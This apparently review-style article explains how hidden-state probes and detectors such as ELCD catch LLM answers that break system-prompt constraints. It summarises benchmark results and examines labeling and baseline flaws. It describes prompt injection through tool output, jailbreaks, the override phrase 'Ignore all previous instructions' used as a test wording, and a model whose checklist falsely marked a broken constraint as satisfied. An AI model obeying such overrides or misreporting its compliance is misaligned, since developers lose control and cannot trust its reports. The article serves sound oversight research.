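# Detecting broken system instructions from a language model's hidden states after it has answered

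## System instructions, hidden states and the points at which an answer can be checked

A large language model generates text by continuing the text before it. Companies that build products on such a model usually start every conversation with their own standing instructions, called the system prompt. The system prompt typically sets the model's role, task, output format and safety guidelines, according to *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle competing instructions. The company intends it to apply for the whole conversation. The user's text follows in a separate user message, which the company cannot see in advance.

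Some standing instructions, called system constraints, are rules about the model's answers, such as writing only in English, using no digits or staying under 50 words. Models sometimes break these constraints, especially when the user asks for something that conflicts with them. Researchers have built detectors meant to catch such answers after the model finishes them but before the user receives them. The detectors use the model's hidden states, which are the internal numbers it computes while processing text.

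*Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a detector named ELCD, gives a small example of the problem. The system prompt requires JSON with the keys "answer" and "reasoning" and no additional text, but the user asks for a description of photosynthesis in plain prose with no JSON formatting. JSON is a text format in which software can look up values by name. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, notes that in some applications a program reads the model's output and typically needs a precise format. A clear paragraph about chlorophyll and sunlight would satisfy the user, but the developer's program would fail to parse it.

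### Which instruction wins

When instructions conflict, the system prompt usually takes precedence. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full privileges no matter who wrote it. The paper proposed an instruction hierarchy in which system messages rank above user messages, and user messages rank above text from third parties, such as the contents of a web page.

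The model should still follow user instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues call compatible lower-ranked instructions "aligned" and incompatible ones "misaligned". If the system prompt sets up a car-salesman bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should switch to Spanish. If the user says that the bot is now a gardening helper, the bot should ignore the instruction. When a model cannot simply ignore a misaligned instruction, it should refuse. In the photosynthesis case, the user's request for a description of photosynthesis is aligned but the request for prose in the same message is misaligned, so the model should output a JSON object that describes photosynthesis.

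Companies rank instructions somewhat differently. OpenAI lists five levels of authority (root, system, developer, user and guideline) and reserves system messages for itself, so an app maker's rules go in "developer" messages, one level above the user's. Researchers who study broken instructions mostly ignore this distinction and use "system" for whatever the developer sets. Anthropic calls the businesses and individuals that build on its models "operators" and normally gives them more trust than users. It adds that this is "not a strict hierarchy" because users have some entitlements that operators cannot override, though a rule about JSON does not involve any of these.

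*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) distinguishes instruction following, which concerns whether a model satisfies a given instruction, from instruction hierarchy, which concerns which of two conflicting instructions prevails. If the user had asked only about photosynthesis and the model had returned JSON without the "reasoning" key, that would be a failure of instruction following. When the model drops JSON because the user wanted prose, the hierarchy has failed. The result is response drift, an answer that breaks a system constraint when the user's message has introduced a competing one.

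Documents and training data rank system instructions above user messages, but nothing in the standard design of a language model enforces that ranking. The system prompt and the user message are joined into one long sequence, with special markers where each message starts, and the model applies the same arithmetic to all of it. Developers instil the ranking through dedicated training, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that a model can still give too much weight to the user's request. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification, partly because no training process can cover every situation and partly because models may generalise from training in unintended ways. A separate check on what the model has written may therefore be useful.

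### From a conversation to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. At this stage the vector for "plain" is much the same wherever the word occurs.

Each layer then updates every vector in two steps. The first, attention, computes a weighted mix of information from the token itself and from the tokens before it. The second passes the result at each position through a small network of its own. Leaving out the details, the vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

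$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, h_2^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right).$$

The hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ is a vector, which researchers also call an activation. A conversation produces one hidden state per token per layer. Llama-2-7B, an open model that Ma and colleagues use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a conversation of 200 tokens yields 6,400 hidden states, or about 26 million numbers. Anyone who builds a detector has to choose which hidden states to keep.

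The list inside the brackets of the formula stops at $t$, so a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The system prompt comes first, so the states of its tokens are the same whatever answer follows. The answer comes last, so the state of each of its tokens can depend on the system prompt, the user message and the answer up to that point.

The same paragraph of prose about photosynthesis violates a system prompt that requires JSON and complies with one that requires prose. A classifier that received only the paragraph could not tell the two cases apart. The hidden states of the paragraph's tokens differ between the two conversations, because attention mixes in information from the different prompts. This is the basic reason to hope that hidden states could reveal a broken instruction. However, attention guarantees only that the prompt can influence the answer's states,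 not that this influence provides a usable signal about compliance.

To generate text, the model uses the last token's state at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the procedure. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) writes the pick as $x_{i+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same system prompt and user message can produce JSON on one run and prose on the next.

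### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. The idea goes back at least to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced it as a tool for studying what each layer of a neural network contributes. In the usual arrangement for language models, as *LPASS* (2025) describes it, researchers attach a simple classifier after each layer and train it to predict a known property of the input, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

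For broken instructions the property is a yes or no. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

To train it, a researcher collects finished conversations and labels each answer as compliant or drifting. The researcher then runs the language model over the conversations, saves the hidden states, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until drifting answers tend to get high values and compliant ones low values. On Llama-2-7B, with one hidden state as input, training fits 4,097 numbers and leaves the model's own parameters, about seven billion, unchanged.

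Retraining the model, unlike adding a probe, changes its billions of parameters and therefore its answers. The aim is to stop the model from drifting, but retraining can also change answers that were fine before. When Wallace and colleagues trained models on the hierarchy, they had to build their data so that the models would not start refusing harmless requests. A probe carries no such risk because it leaves the model's answers unchanged, but this also means it can only flag a problem, not fix it. In ELCD, Ma and colleagues likewise keep the language model frozen and train only a compact network on top of its hidden states, although that network has several layers and is not linear.

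A probe needs a model's hidden states, which are unavailable to someone who rents the model over the internet and receives only text. The method therefore suits organisations that run an open-weight model on their own machines, or the company that owns the model. A probe is also specific to its backbone, the model whose hidden states it was fitted to. Another model may have vectors of a different length, and even if the lengths match, the 500th number in one model has no particular relation to the 500th number in the other.

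### Before, during and after generation

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the external safeguards that developers put around language models, groups them by whether they act before the input reaches the model, while the model is computing, or after it has produced its output. Most of the systems below look for harmful content rather than broken formatting rules, but formatting rules can be checked at the same three points.

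Before generation, a check on the photosynthesis conversation can use the system prompt and the user message, which are enough to show that the system prompt requires JSON and the user asks for prose. The check can also use hidden states, since the model processes the prompt before it writes anything. *PGuard* (2026), a safeguard that runs on the model's own hidden states, classifies the prompt before the answer begins. Stopping a bad request at this stage avoids the computation needed to generate an answer, but there is no answer to check yet. The model may well ignore the request for prose and return perfect JSON, so a developer who blocks every conflicting request will also block the conversations that the model would have handled correctly.

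During generation, evidence arrives token by token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier that assesses the prompt and then each new token, so that the surrounding software can stop an answer partway through. In the photosynthesis case, the first token may reveal the format, since an opening curly bracket suggests JSON and the word "Photosynthesis" suggests prose. Other violations of the same system constraint appear late. The model might write a valid JSON object and then add a closing sentence, which breaks the rule against additional text, or it might close the object without having written the "reasoning" key. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies this as the general weakness of checks during generation, which have to judge each token without seeing the ones that follow.

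The point at which an answer can be checked depends on the constraint. If the rule is "no digits", the first digit breaks it and nothing later can undo that. If the rule is "at least 300 words", every answer looks like a violation until it reaches the 300th word, so a checker can confirm a violation only once the answer has ended.

Many chat products show each token to the user as soon as the model produces it, so the user has already read part of a bad answer by the time a late warning arrives. *SentGuard* (2026) checks the answer one sentence at a time, holding each sentence back from the display until it passes while the model writes the next.

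ELCD works after generation, when the answer is complete and any closing sentence or missing key is visible. The application lets the model finish, computes a score for the complete conversation, and either delivers the answer or flags it. Ma and colleagues suggest options for handling a flagged answer, such as rejecting it, generating a new one with a stronger reminder of the system prompt, or passing it to a human reviewer. A check after generation comes too late to save any computation, and the user has to wait for the full answer before seeing any of it. The wait hardly matters for a short JSON object that a program will consume, but it might for a long essay in a chat window.

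In this example, a few lines of ordinary code could parse the finished answer and look for the two keys. A program that uses fixed rules to decide whether a text meets a constraint is called a verifier. Wherever someone can write a verifier, it is a serious alternative to any detector based on hidden states.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector of this sort outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Suppose that ten users send the photosynthesis request with its demand for prose. A verifier establishes that four of the answers drifted and six complied. A made-up detector, which has no access to the verifier, gives them these scores:

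| Answer | Detector's score | Verifier's finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | drift |
| B | 0.88 | drift |
| C | 0.74 | compliant |
| D | 0.69 | drift |
| E | 0.52 | compliant |
| F | 0.41 | compliant |
| G | 0.37 | drift |
| H | 0.22 | compliant |
| I | 0.15 | compliant |
| J | 0.06 | compliant |

At a threshold of 0.60, the detector flags A, B, C and D. These include three of the four drifting answers, so the true-positive rate (the share of violations caught) is 75%. The other, C, is one of the six compliant answers, so the false-positive rate (the share of compliant answers wrongly flagged) is about 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes the false alarm on C but also makes the detector miss D, so the true-positive rate falls to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0%. Catching G requires a threshold below 0.37. At 0.30, the true-positive rate reaches 100%, but C, E and F are all false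 alarms, so the false-positive rate rises to 50%.

No threshold gets all ten right, because C scores higher than D and G. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so a better detector would have to order the answers better. Researchers therefore often compare detectors at a fixed catch rate (FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of violations) or across all thresholds, as PR-AUC does.

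The rates also depend on what is counted. Wang and colleagues, who study attacks on models, compute the false-positive rate over harmless user queries, whereas for response drift it is computed over answers. All ten users above sent a conflicting request, so a filter that flagged all ten requests would have recognised the conflict correctly every time. As a drift detector, it would have a false-positive rate of 100%, because it would have flagged all six requests that were answered in proper JSON.

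A false-positive rate that looks tolerable in a table can produce mostly false alarms in a live service where drift is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 answers drift, and that the detector keeps the rates it had at the 0.60 threshold. It would catch 75 of the 100, but it would also flag one in six of the 9,900 compliant answers, which is 1,650 false alarms. Only about 4% of its flags would point to a real violation.

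## What counts as response drift

Ma and colleagues define response drift with a formula. Let $S$ be the set of constraints in the system prompt, $U$ the set of constraints in the user's message and $R$ the finished answer, and write $R \models S$ when the answer satisfies the system's constraints. In this notation, which is a little shorter than theirs, the label $y$ is

$$y = 1 \ \text{ when } \ U \setminus S \neq \varnothing \ \text{ and } \ R \not\models S; \qquad y = 0 \ \text{ in every other case.}$$

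The backslash means set difference, so the first requirement, the conflict condition, holds when the user's message contains at least one constraint that the system prompt does not. Ma and colleagues describe such a constraint as "incompatible with or external to" the system's. The second requirement, the violation condition, holds when the answer breaks a system constraint. An answer is labeled 1, for drift, only if both conditions hold. In the photosynthesis conversation, the user's demand for prose meets the conflict condition whatever the model does, so the label depends on whether the answer is a JSON object with the two keys and nothing else.

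The formula for drift does not require a gradual change, although Ma and colleagues describe answers that gradually move away from the system's requirements. If the system prompt demands English and the user demands French, an answer that is in French from the first word counts as drift, and so does one that switches to French in its last paragraph.

Ma and colleagues also describe drift as the model breaking system instructions to satisfy the user. The formula doesn't capture this either, because it requires a user constraint and a broken system constraint but no causal link between them, so some of its labels are odd.

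### Hard cases

The answers below are invented. The constraints come from ELCD's training data, except for the friendly tone.

| System constraint | Constraint in the user's message | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 words | none | 250 words | 0 |
| At least 300 words | friendly tone | 250 friendly words | 1 |
| JSON with two keys, no other text | plain prose, no JSON | "I can't help with that." | 1 |
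| No digits | at least three digits | "I can't help with that." | 0 |
| Exactly 10 sentences | at least five sentences | 10 sentences | 0 |
| Exactly 10 sentences | at least five sentences | 7 sentences | 1 |
| At least five sentences | exactly 10 sentences | 3 sentences | 1 |

The 250-word answer in the top row breaks the developer's rule but gets label 0 because the user added no constraint. Ma and colleagues call label 0 "Compliance" and define it in words as an answer that satisfies the system's constraints, so their formula contradicts their written definition in this case. This could easily happen in their data. Half of the examples, the "normal" ones, have an empty user message, and any answer under 300 words to one of these would enter training as compliant. A detector that reproduced these labels perfectly would not flag the short answer.

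If the message asks for a friendly tone, the same failure gets label 1. That request is external to the length rule but compatible with it, and it probably had nothing to do with the missing 50 words. Most real messages add some constraint of this kind, so on a literal reading the conflict condition would nearly always hold in a live service, and drift would mean little more than "any broken system constraint". That broader definition may be more useful to a developer, who needs the 300 words either way. But ELCD's training pairs don't cover it, because the two constraints in each pair concern the same feature of the answer, such as its language or length.

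Refusals don't fit the idea of yielding well, because a model that refuses has not given in to anyone. When the developer requires JSON and the user asks for a description of photosynthesis, "I can't help with that" satisfies neither, and it counts as drift (label 1) because it is not a JSON object. Under a ban on digits, the same sentence satisfies the system constraint and gets label 0. The label of a refusal therefore depends on the kind of constraint, not on whose instruction the model followed. A model could refuse exactly as Wallace and colleagues recommend and still get the drift label. McCauley and colleagues score refusals in much the same way in their benchmark, where a refusal can satisfy a prohibition but fails any test that requires an action or specific content. Label 1 is still the right outcome for a developer whose program needs JSON.

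"Exactly 10 sentences" and "at least five sentences" are not really in conflict, since a ten-sentence answer satisfies both. If the system prompt requires exactly ten and the user asks for at least five, a seven-sentence answer follows the user and breaks the system constraint, which is drift in the intended sense. But Ma and colleagues also use every pair with the roles swapped. When the system prompt requires at least five sentences and the user asks for exactly ten, any answer that obeys the user also satisfies the system prompt. Only an answer of four sentences or fewer can break the system constraint, and it breaks the user's as well. Label 1 can therefore never mark a model that followed the user instead of the system prompt in this setting. The effect is limited, because this is one of 16 settings (eight kinds of constraint, each in both directions), with 100 of the 1,600 conflict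 examples.

### Open and subtle conflicts

According to the abstract of the ELCD paper, drift occurs "despite seemingly compliant inputs". But in the training data, anyone who saw both messages would notice the conflict before the model answered. The conflicting instructions are English only against French only, all capitals against all lowercase, and five numbered items against a single paragraph with no list.

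The phrase is defensible in a narrower sense. "Respond in French only" contains nothing malicious, so a filter that checks only the user's message for attacks has no basis for blocking it. A filter that compared the message with the system prompt would be much more likely to catch the conflict. ELCD's training conflicts therefore cannot show that hidden states reveal conflicts that a careful check of the input would miss.

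McCauley and colleagues include conflicts that are harder to see. In one of their examples, the system prompt forbids the word "example". In the explicit version of the request, the user tells the model to say the word. In the implicit version, the user asks what "e.g." means in English and requests a couple of examples. The user does not mention the rule and may not know it exists, but a natural reply would break it. Similarly, under a ban on digits, a user might ask when the French Revolution began, and most models would write "1789".

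ELCD's formula may mislabel this kind of case. The question about the French Revolution contains no explicit constraint. Unless $U$ also includes implied constraints, the conflict condition fails and the answer "1789" gets label 0, even though it breaks the rule. Ma and colleagues say only that a "semantic mapping" extracts the constraints from an instruction, without specifying how much should be inferred.

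### How often models break system constraints

McCauley and colleagues ran 499 tests in which a user request conflicts with a system constraint. They tested 32 model configurations, some of which are the same model with different reasoning settings, and ran every test five times. They used fixed rules to decide whether each answer passed, with help from a language model where the answer's meaning mattered.

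On average, the models complied in 84.6% of these conflicts. In the rest, they broke the system constraint or failed to return any answer. Compliance ranged from 56.4% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 98.5% for GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting. On separate tests where the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, average compliance was 96.6%, so most of the failures seem to come from the conflict itself rather than a general inability to follow the rules.

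Compliance varied widely with the type of constraint. Models kept to the topics and opinions that the system prompt allowed 93.8% of the time. They followed rules on format, wording and language, which are closest to ELCD's constraints, 84.5% of the time. They did worst when banned from calling any tools (outside programs that a model can use), obeying 53.2% of the time.

Models complied with implicit requests only slightly less often than with explicit ones, averaging 83.1% against 85.8%. The gap was larger for some models. The reasoning version of Grok 4.20 fell from 96.3% on explicit requests to 86.3% on implicit ones, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 52.1% to 57.9%.

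Developers can prevent many of these failures by rewording the system prompt. In a comparison of 99 matched tests with explicit requests, compliance averaged 78.3% when the system prompt stated the constraint plainly and 93.2% when it added further clauses, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. Rewording takes little effort and needs no access to hidden states, but it was not enough for every model. Qwen 3 235B's compliance rose from 33.1% to only 70.6%.

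These percentages do not measure how often answers drift in a live service, because all 499 tests contain a conflict by design and ordinary users may rarely send one. They do suggest that a detector would find more drift in open-weight models, the main candidates for such a detector, which complied 78.6% of the time, against 88.7% for closed models. ELCD's five backbones are older than the tested models and not among them.

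### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and task drift

A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in text the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to change what the model does. The term describes how an instruction reaches the model, while response drift describes what the model wrote, so an injection that the model ignores causes no drift. Drift also doesn't require an attacker, since a user can cause it by asking for a reply in French when the system instructions require another language.

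Ma and colleagues use "injection" more broadly, to include a user's open attempt to override the system prompt. Their formula, though, only considers constraints in the user's instruction. If a user asked for a summary of an email and an instruction planted in it made the model abandon JSON, the answer would probably not count as drift, even though the developer's program would still fail. McCauley and colleagues test planted instructions separately, by placing them in the output of tools. Compliance there averaged only 69.6%, so good results on conflicts with users don't guarantee good results in applications that read outside text.

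Jailbreaks are prompts written to obtain content that a model has been trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak that succeeds without a system prompt is not drift, because it breaks no system constraint. Drift can also be harmless, as when an assistant told to answer only in English answers in French. The two overlap when the system prompt contains a safety rule. McCauley and colleagues mostly chose requests that are harmless in themselves, so that they would not mistake the effects of safety training for obedience to the system prompt.

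Task drift, which tools such as TaskTracker are designed to detect, is also different. It occurs when instructions in the text a model is processing divert it from the task its user set.

### Constraints lost over many turns

Models can also break a constraint that nobody has challenged. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, gave four open-weight models a test set of 816 puzzles that grow over four to ten turns. In one type, the model has to seat six to eight people around a table, and each turn adds one to three rules about who may sit where. The others involve scheduling events and matching people to attributes. The model must give a complete solution at every turn, and a solver (a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together) checks it against all the rules so far.

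The software also keeps a ledger of the rules it has extracted from the conversation. Kawada calls it a contradiction when the rules in the ledger cannot all be satisfied together. If they can, but the model's solution breaks at least one of them, he calls the error "satisfiable drift".

In the best of his four methods, he told the model what was wrong with its solution and allowed up to two retries. With this method, accuracy over all turns ranged from 30.0% for Qwen3-8B to 68.7% for gpt-oss-20b. Between 98% and 100% of the remaining errors were satisfiable drift. Accuracy fell steeply as the conversations went on. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, got 93% of first turns right but only 40% of tenth turns.

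The figure of 98–100% is not very surprising, because Kawada's puzzle generator accepts only rules that can all hold together. The ledger can become contradictory only if a wrong rule gets into it, so nearly every other error had to be an answer that broke a consistent ledger. Kawada attributes these errors to forgetting, but the puzzle is also harder at the tenth turn than at the first, with many more rules to satisfy at once. A model could remember every rule and still fail to find a seating plan that works.

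Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested the forgetting explanation more directly. His benchmark, DriftBench, is unrelated to Kawada's Drift-Bench. Kruthof wrote 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a minimum sample size, and a list of forbidden additions. A model proposes a study that fits the brief and then revises it over six turns. In the pressure condition, the user asks the model to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design and add one more component. Other conditions use a single turn, a neutral "Continue." or reminders of the brief. Seven models completed 2,116 usable runs in total.

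After each of the first five turns, the model had to reproduce the constraints word for word in a separate copy of the conversation. This exchange never entered the main conversation, so it could not influence later turns. Accuracy at the last restatement averaged 97.3%, and most of the shortfall came from a length limit that cut off Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies. The models' proposals kept to the constraints less reliably. Kruthof calculates a "knows-but-violates" rate, the share of pressure runs in which the model correctly restated at least 80% of the brief's constraints and forbidden additions but its final proposal scored less than full marks for keeping the hard constraints. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, served as alternative judges.

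| Model | Rate, judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Rate, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The two judges give very different rates, though both give GPT-5.4 the lowest. "Violates" is too strong a word for most of these runs. A proposal falls short of full marks if it stretches even one constraint or handles it ambiguously, and with Opus as judge, 91.1% of the runs counted in the rate were of this milder sort. Human raters, who give a better idea of the clear violations, found at least one in 15 of 41 pressure runs (37%), compared with 2 of 26 single-turn runs (8%). The samples are small, but the increase under pressure is hard to dismiss.

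One run by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows that a model can restate a constraint correctly while violating it. The brief excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. The model's first proposal set the limit at 1,000, and every later version kept the mistake. The final checklist marked the constraint as satisfied. When asked to restate the brief after the fifth turn, the model reproduced all the constraints correctly. This run doesn't show the effect of pressure, because the mistake appeared before any pressure began.

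Reminders helped only some models. When Kruthof had the models return to the brief after the second and fourth turns, the rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. So if a flagged answer is regenerated with a stronger reminder of the system prompt, as ELCD suggests, the new answer may need checking too.

The errors that Kawada and Kruthof report are not response drift in ELCD's sense, because the broken constraints come from the user rather than the system prompt. Kruthof's pressure prompts do resemble the subtle conflicts that ELCD's training data lack. For example, "make it more novel" contradicts no constraint in the brief, but it can lead the model to a proposal that breaks several of them. His restatement test also shows that a model can reproduce a constraint that its own proposal breaks, so evidence that the constraint is still present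 in the model's hidden states would not show that the answer complies.

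## What hidden states reveal about compliance

A model's hidden states might carry a signal about compliance that a detector could use, or they might add nothing to what a reader can already see in the prompt and the answer. Much of the interest in such a signal goes back to *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2025), which reported that a linear probe could often predict, before the model had written a word, whether it would follow an instruction. "Know" here means only that the hidden states correlate with whether the model follows the instruction.

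### The instruction-following dimension

Hidden states differ between prompts for many reasons, such as whether the task is to write a résumé or a joke. To reduce the influence of the task, Heo and colleagues paired five kinds of instruction with the same 100 writing tasks. The instructions tell the model to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word a minimum number of times, leave a minimum number of placeholders, or end with an exact phrase. Each prompt contains one task and one instruction that don't conflict, so a failure to follow the instruction is never response drift.

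Four open-weight models answered the prompts, always choosing the most probable next token, and a verifier marked each answer as a success or a failure. Heo and colleagues then trained linear probes on hidden states from the last token of the prompt, a token halfway through the answer, and the last token of the answer. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and a state further along it gets a higher score. The researchers call this direction the "instruction-following dimension".

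They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. To test the probes on new tasks, they trained on 70% of the tasks and tested on the rest. For new kinds of instruction, they trained on four kinds and tested on the fifth. The last column of the table shows the score a predictor would get from the kind of instruction alone, calculated from the success rates in the paper.

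| Model | New tasks, before the answer | New tasks, halfway | New tasks, after the answer | New kind of instruction, before the answer | Kind of instruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The probes' scores on new tasks may reflect the kind of instruction in the prompt rather than whether the model followed it. As the last column shows, Llama-2-7B used a word often enough in 86% of cases but avoided forbidden words in only 19%, so knowing the kind of instruction is enough to make a good guess at the outcome. If the test set mixes all five kinds, as the description of the split suggests, this guess ranks the answers slightly better than the probes do. A probe that had learned only to recognise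 the kind of instruction would do well on new tasks and no better than chance on a new kind, and Heo and colleagues found this pattern.

Training on more kinds of instruction did not help. With 23 kinds in eight categories, and 20 tasks for each, the average score on a category absent from training stayed between 0.44 and 0.57 for states before the answer. Scores varied widely between categories. For Phi-3-mini, a probe scored 0.81 on formatting instructions but 0.13 on instructions about required content such as placeholders, where it ranked most of the pairs backwards. With so few examples, some of this variation must be noise.

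There is some evidence that the direction affects behaviour. When Heo and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's state before the answer began, the success rate rose from 57% to 59% for Llama-2-7B and from 58% to 64% for Mistral-7B. Adding a random direction lowered both rates slightly. The gains are small, and they tuned the multiple separately for each model and kind of instruction.

The researchers also tested what the instruction-following dimension represents. They changed 20 prompts that forbid certain keywords in three ways, rewording them with the same meaning, making the instruction easier, and swapping in a more familiar task. In both Llama-2 models, the change in hidden states aligned most closely with the dimension when only the wording had changed. Wording does influence whether models comply, so this may not be a flaw. But the dimension responded more to phrasing than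 to the difficulty of the instruction, which makes it doubtful that it represents compliance in general.

### Large and small mistakes

*Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by an overlapping team, tests whether the same four models could judge existing answers. In ordinary test data, failed answers tended to be longer than successful ones, so a method could score well by measuring length. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 write correct and incorrect answers of similar length.

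One prompt is a request for a short résumé containing the keywords "friends" and "Hanson". A plainly wrong answer contains neither keyword, while a subtly wrong one mentions Hanson Chemicals but has "colleagues" instead of "friends". The easy test compares correct answers with plainly wrong ones, and the hard test compares them with subtly wrong ones. A third, "realistic" test uses answers that five language models wrote on their own, with no control for length.

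Heo and colleagues compared the probes with six methods that need no training. Some ask the model directly, for example by requesting a rating from 0 to 9, and others use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. Each cell gives the probe's AUROC, followed by the best AUROC among the six methods.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.61 |
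| Llama-2-7B | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.61 / 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.79 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.62 | 0.72 / 0.63 |

A probe on the hidden states detected plainly wrong answers better than anything the models said about them when asked. On subtly wrong answers, the probe never beat the best alternative and was close to guessing. In the realistic test, wrong answers averaged 308 tokens and correct ones 235, so some of the probe's score may come from length. The best alternative in that test, the probability of the whole answer, is also affected by length because it falls as the answer gets longer.

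The hard cases matter in practice. A response that omits a required keyword breaks the developer's rule even if a casual reader wouldn't notice, and a keyword search would find the omission immediately.

### Conflicts between the system prompt and the user

Both of these studies test a single instruction on its own. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Its benchmark has 41 pairs of conflicting constraints, such as JSON versus plain English, bulleted versus numbered lists, and past versus present tense. Each pair has a verifier that checks which constraint the answer followed.

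Each pair of constraints appears in both directions. For example, the system prompt requires JSON in half of one pair's tests and plain English in the other half. The researchers combined every pair with 50 tasks, five wordings of the system prompt and five of the user's message, which gives 102,500 conflicts per model. The wordings range from the bare constraint to "Ignore all previous instructions". The researchers also ran tests with only one of the two constraints, or with both in the user's message.

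Given only one constraint, each of the eight models followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting constraints, the models followed the system prompt and not the user in 10% to 96% of answers, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate. It followed a constraint 29 percentage points less often when the constraint was in the system prompt than when both constraints were in the user's message. Gemma-4-31B followed a constraint 45 points more often when it was in the system prompt.

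Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict which side would win, using the state of the last prompt token. Because the user nearly always wins on this model, ordinary accuracy would be misleading. A program that always answered "user" would be right about nine times in ten. They therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each outcome:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{system wins correctly predicted}}{\text{all system wins}} + \frac{\text{user wins correctly predicted}}{\text{all user wins}}\right).$$

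The program that always answers "user" gets 100% on one half and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, compared with 0.97 for the best probe. When the researchers shuffled the labels before training, accuracy fell to 0.49–0.50, so the probe was not simply memorising its training examples.

### Why chance is the wrong comparison

A score of 0.97, against a chance level of 0.50, does not necessarily show that a probe has found a hidden signal. Suppose that a model follows the system prompt in nearly all conflicts about language and the user in nearly all conflicts about JSON. The hidden state encodes the topic of the conflict, because the model has just read the prompt. A probe could therefore predict the winner well by recognising the topic, and so could anyone who read the prompt.

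To measure this effect, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a second classifier without hidden states, using only four facts about each test, which they call metadata: the constraint pair, the wording of the system prompt, the wording of the user's message, and the direction. This classifier reached 0.80. Hidden states therefore added 17 percentage points, which is still a lot but much less than the 47-point gain over chance.

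Even 0.80 is probably too low a bar. The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up one contribution from each fact:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_{\text{pair}} + b_{\text{system wording}} + g_{\text{user wording}} + k\,d.$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the system prompt wins, $d$ is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, and $k$ is the same for all 41 pairs. A model might always choose plain English over JSON and bulleted lists over numbered ones, regardless of which prompt asks for which. In the benchmark's ordering, the system prompt would then win the first conflict only when $d=0$ and the second only when $d=1$. Anyone who read the prompts could predict both outcomes perfectly, but no single value of $k$ would fit both.

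Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, cites earlier findings that models given conflicting instructions sometimes fall back on their own preferences, such as longer answers or lowercase text. Balp-Straffon and colleagues do not report a baseline with a separate direction term for each pair. Such a baseline would capture these preferences and would probably score above 0.80, which would shrink the 17-point gap.

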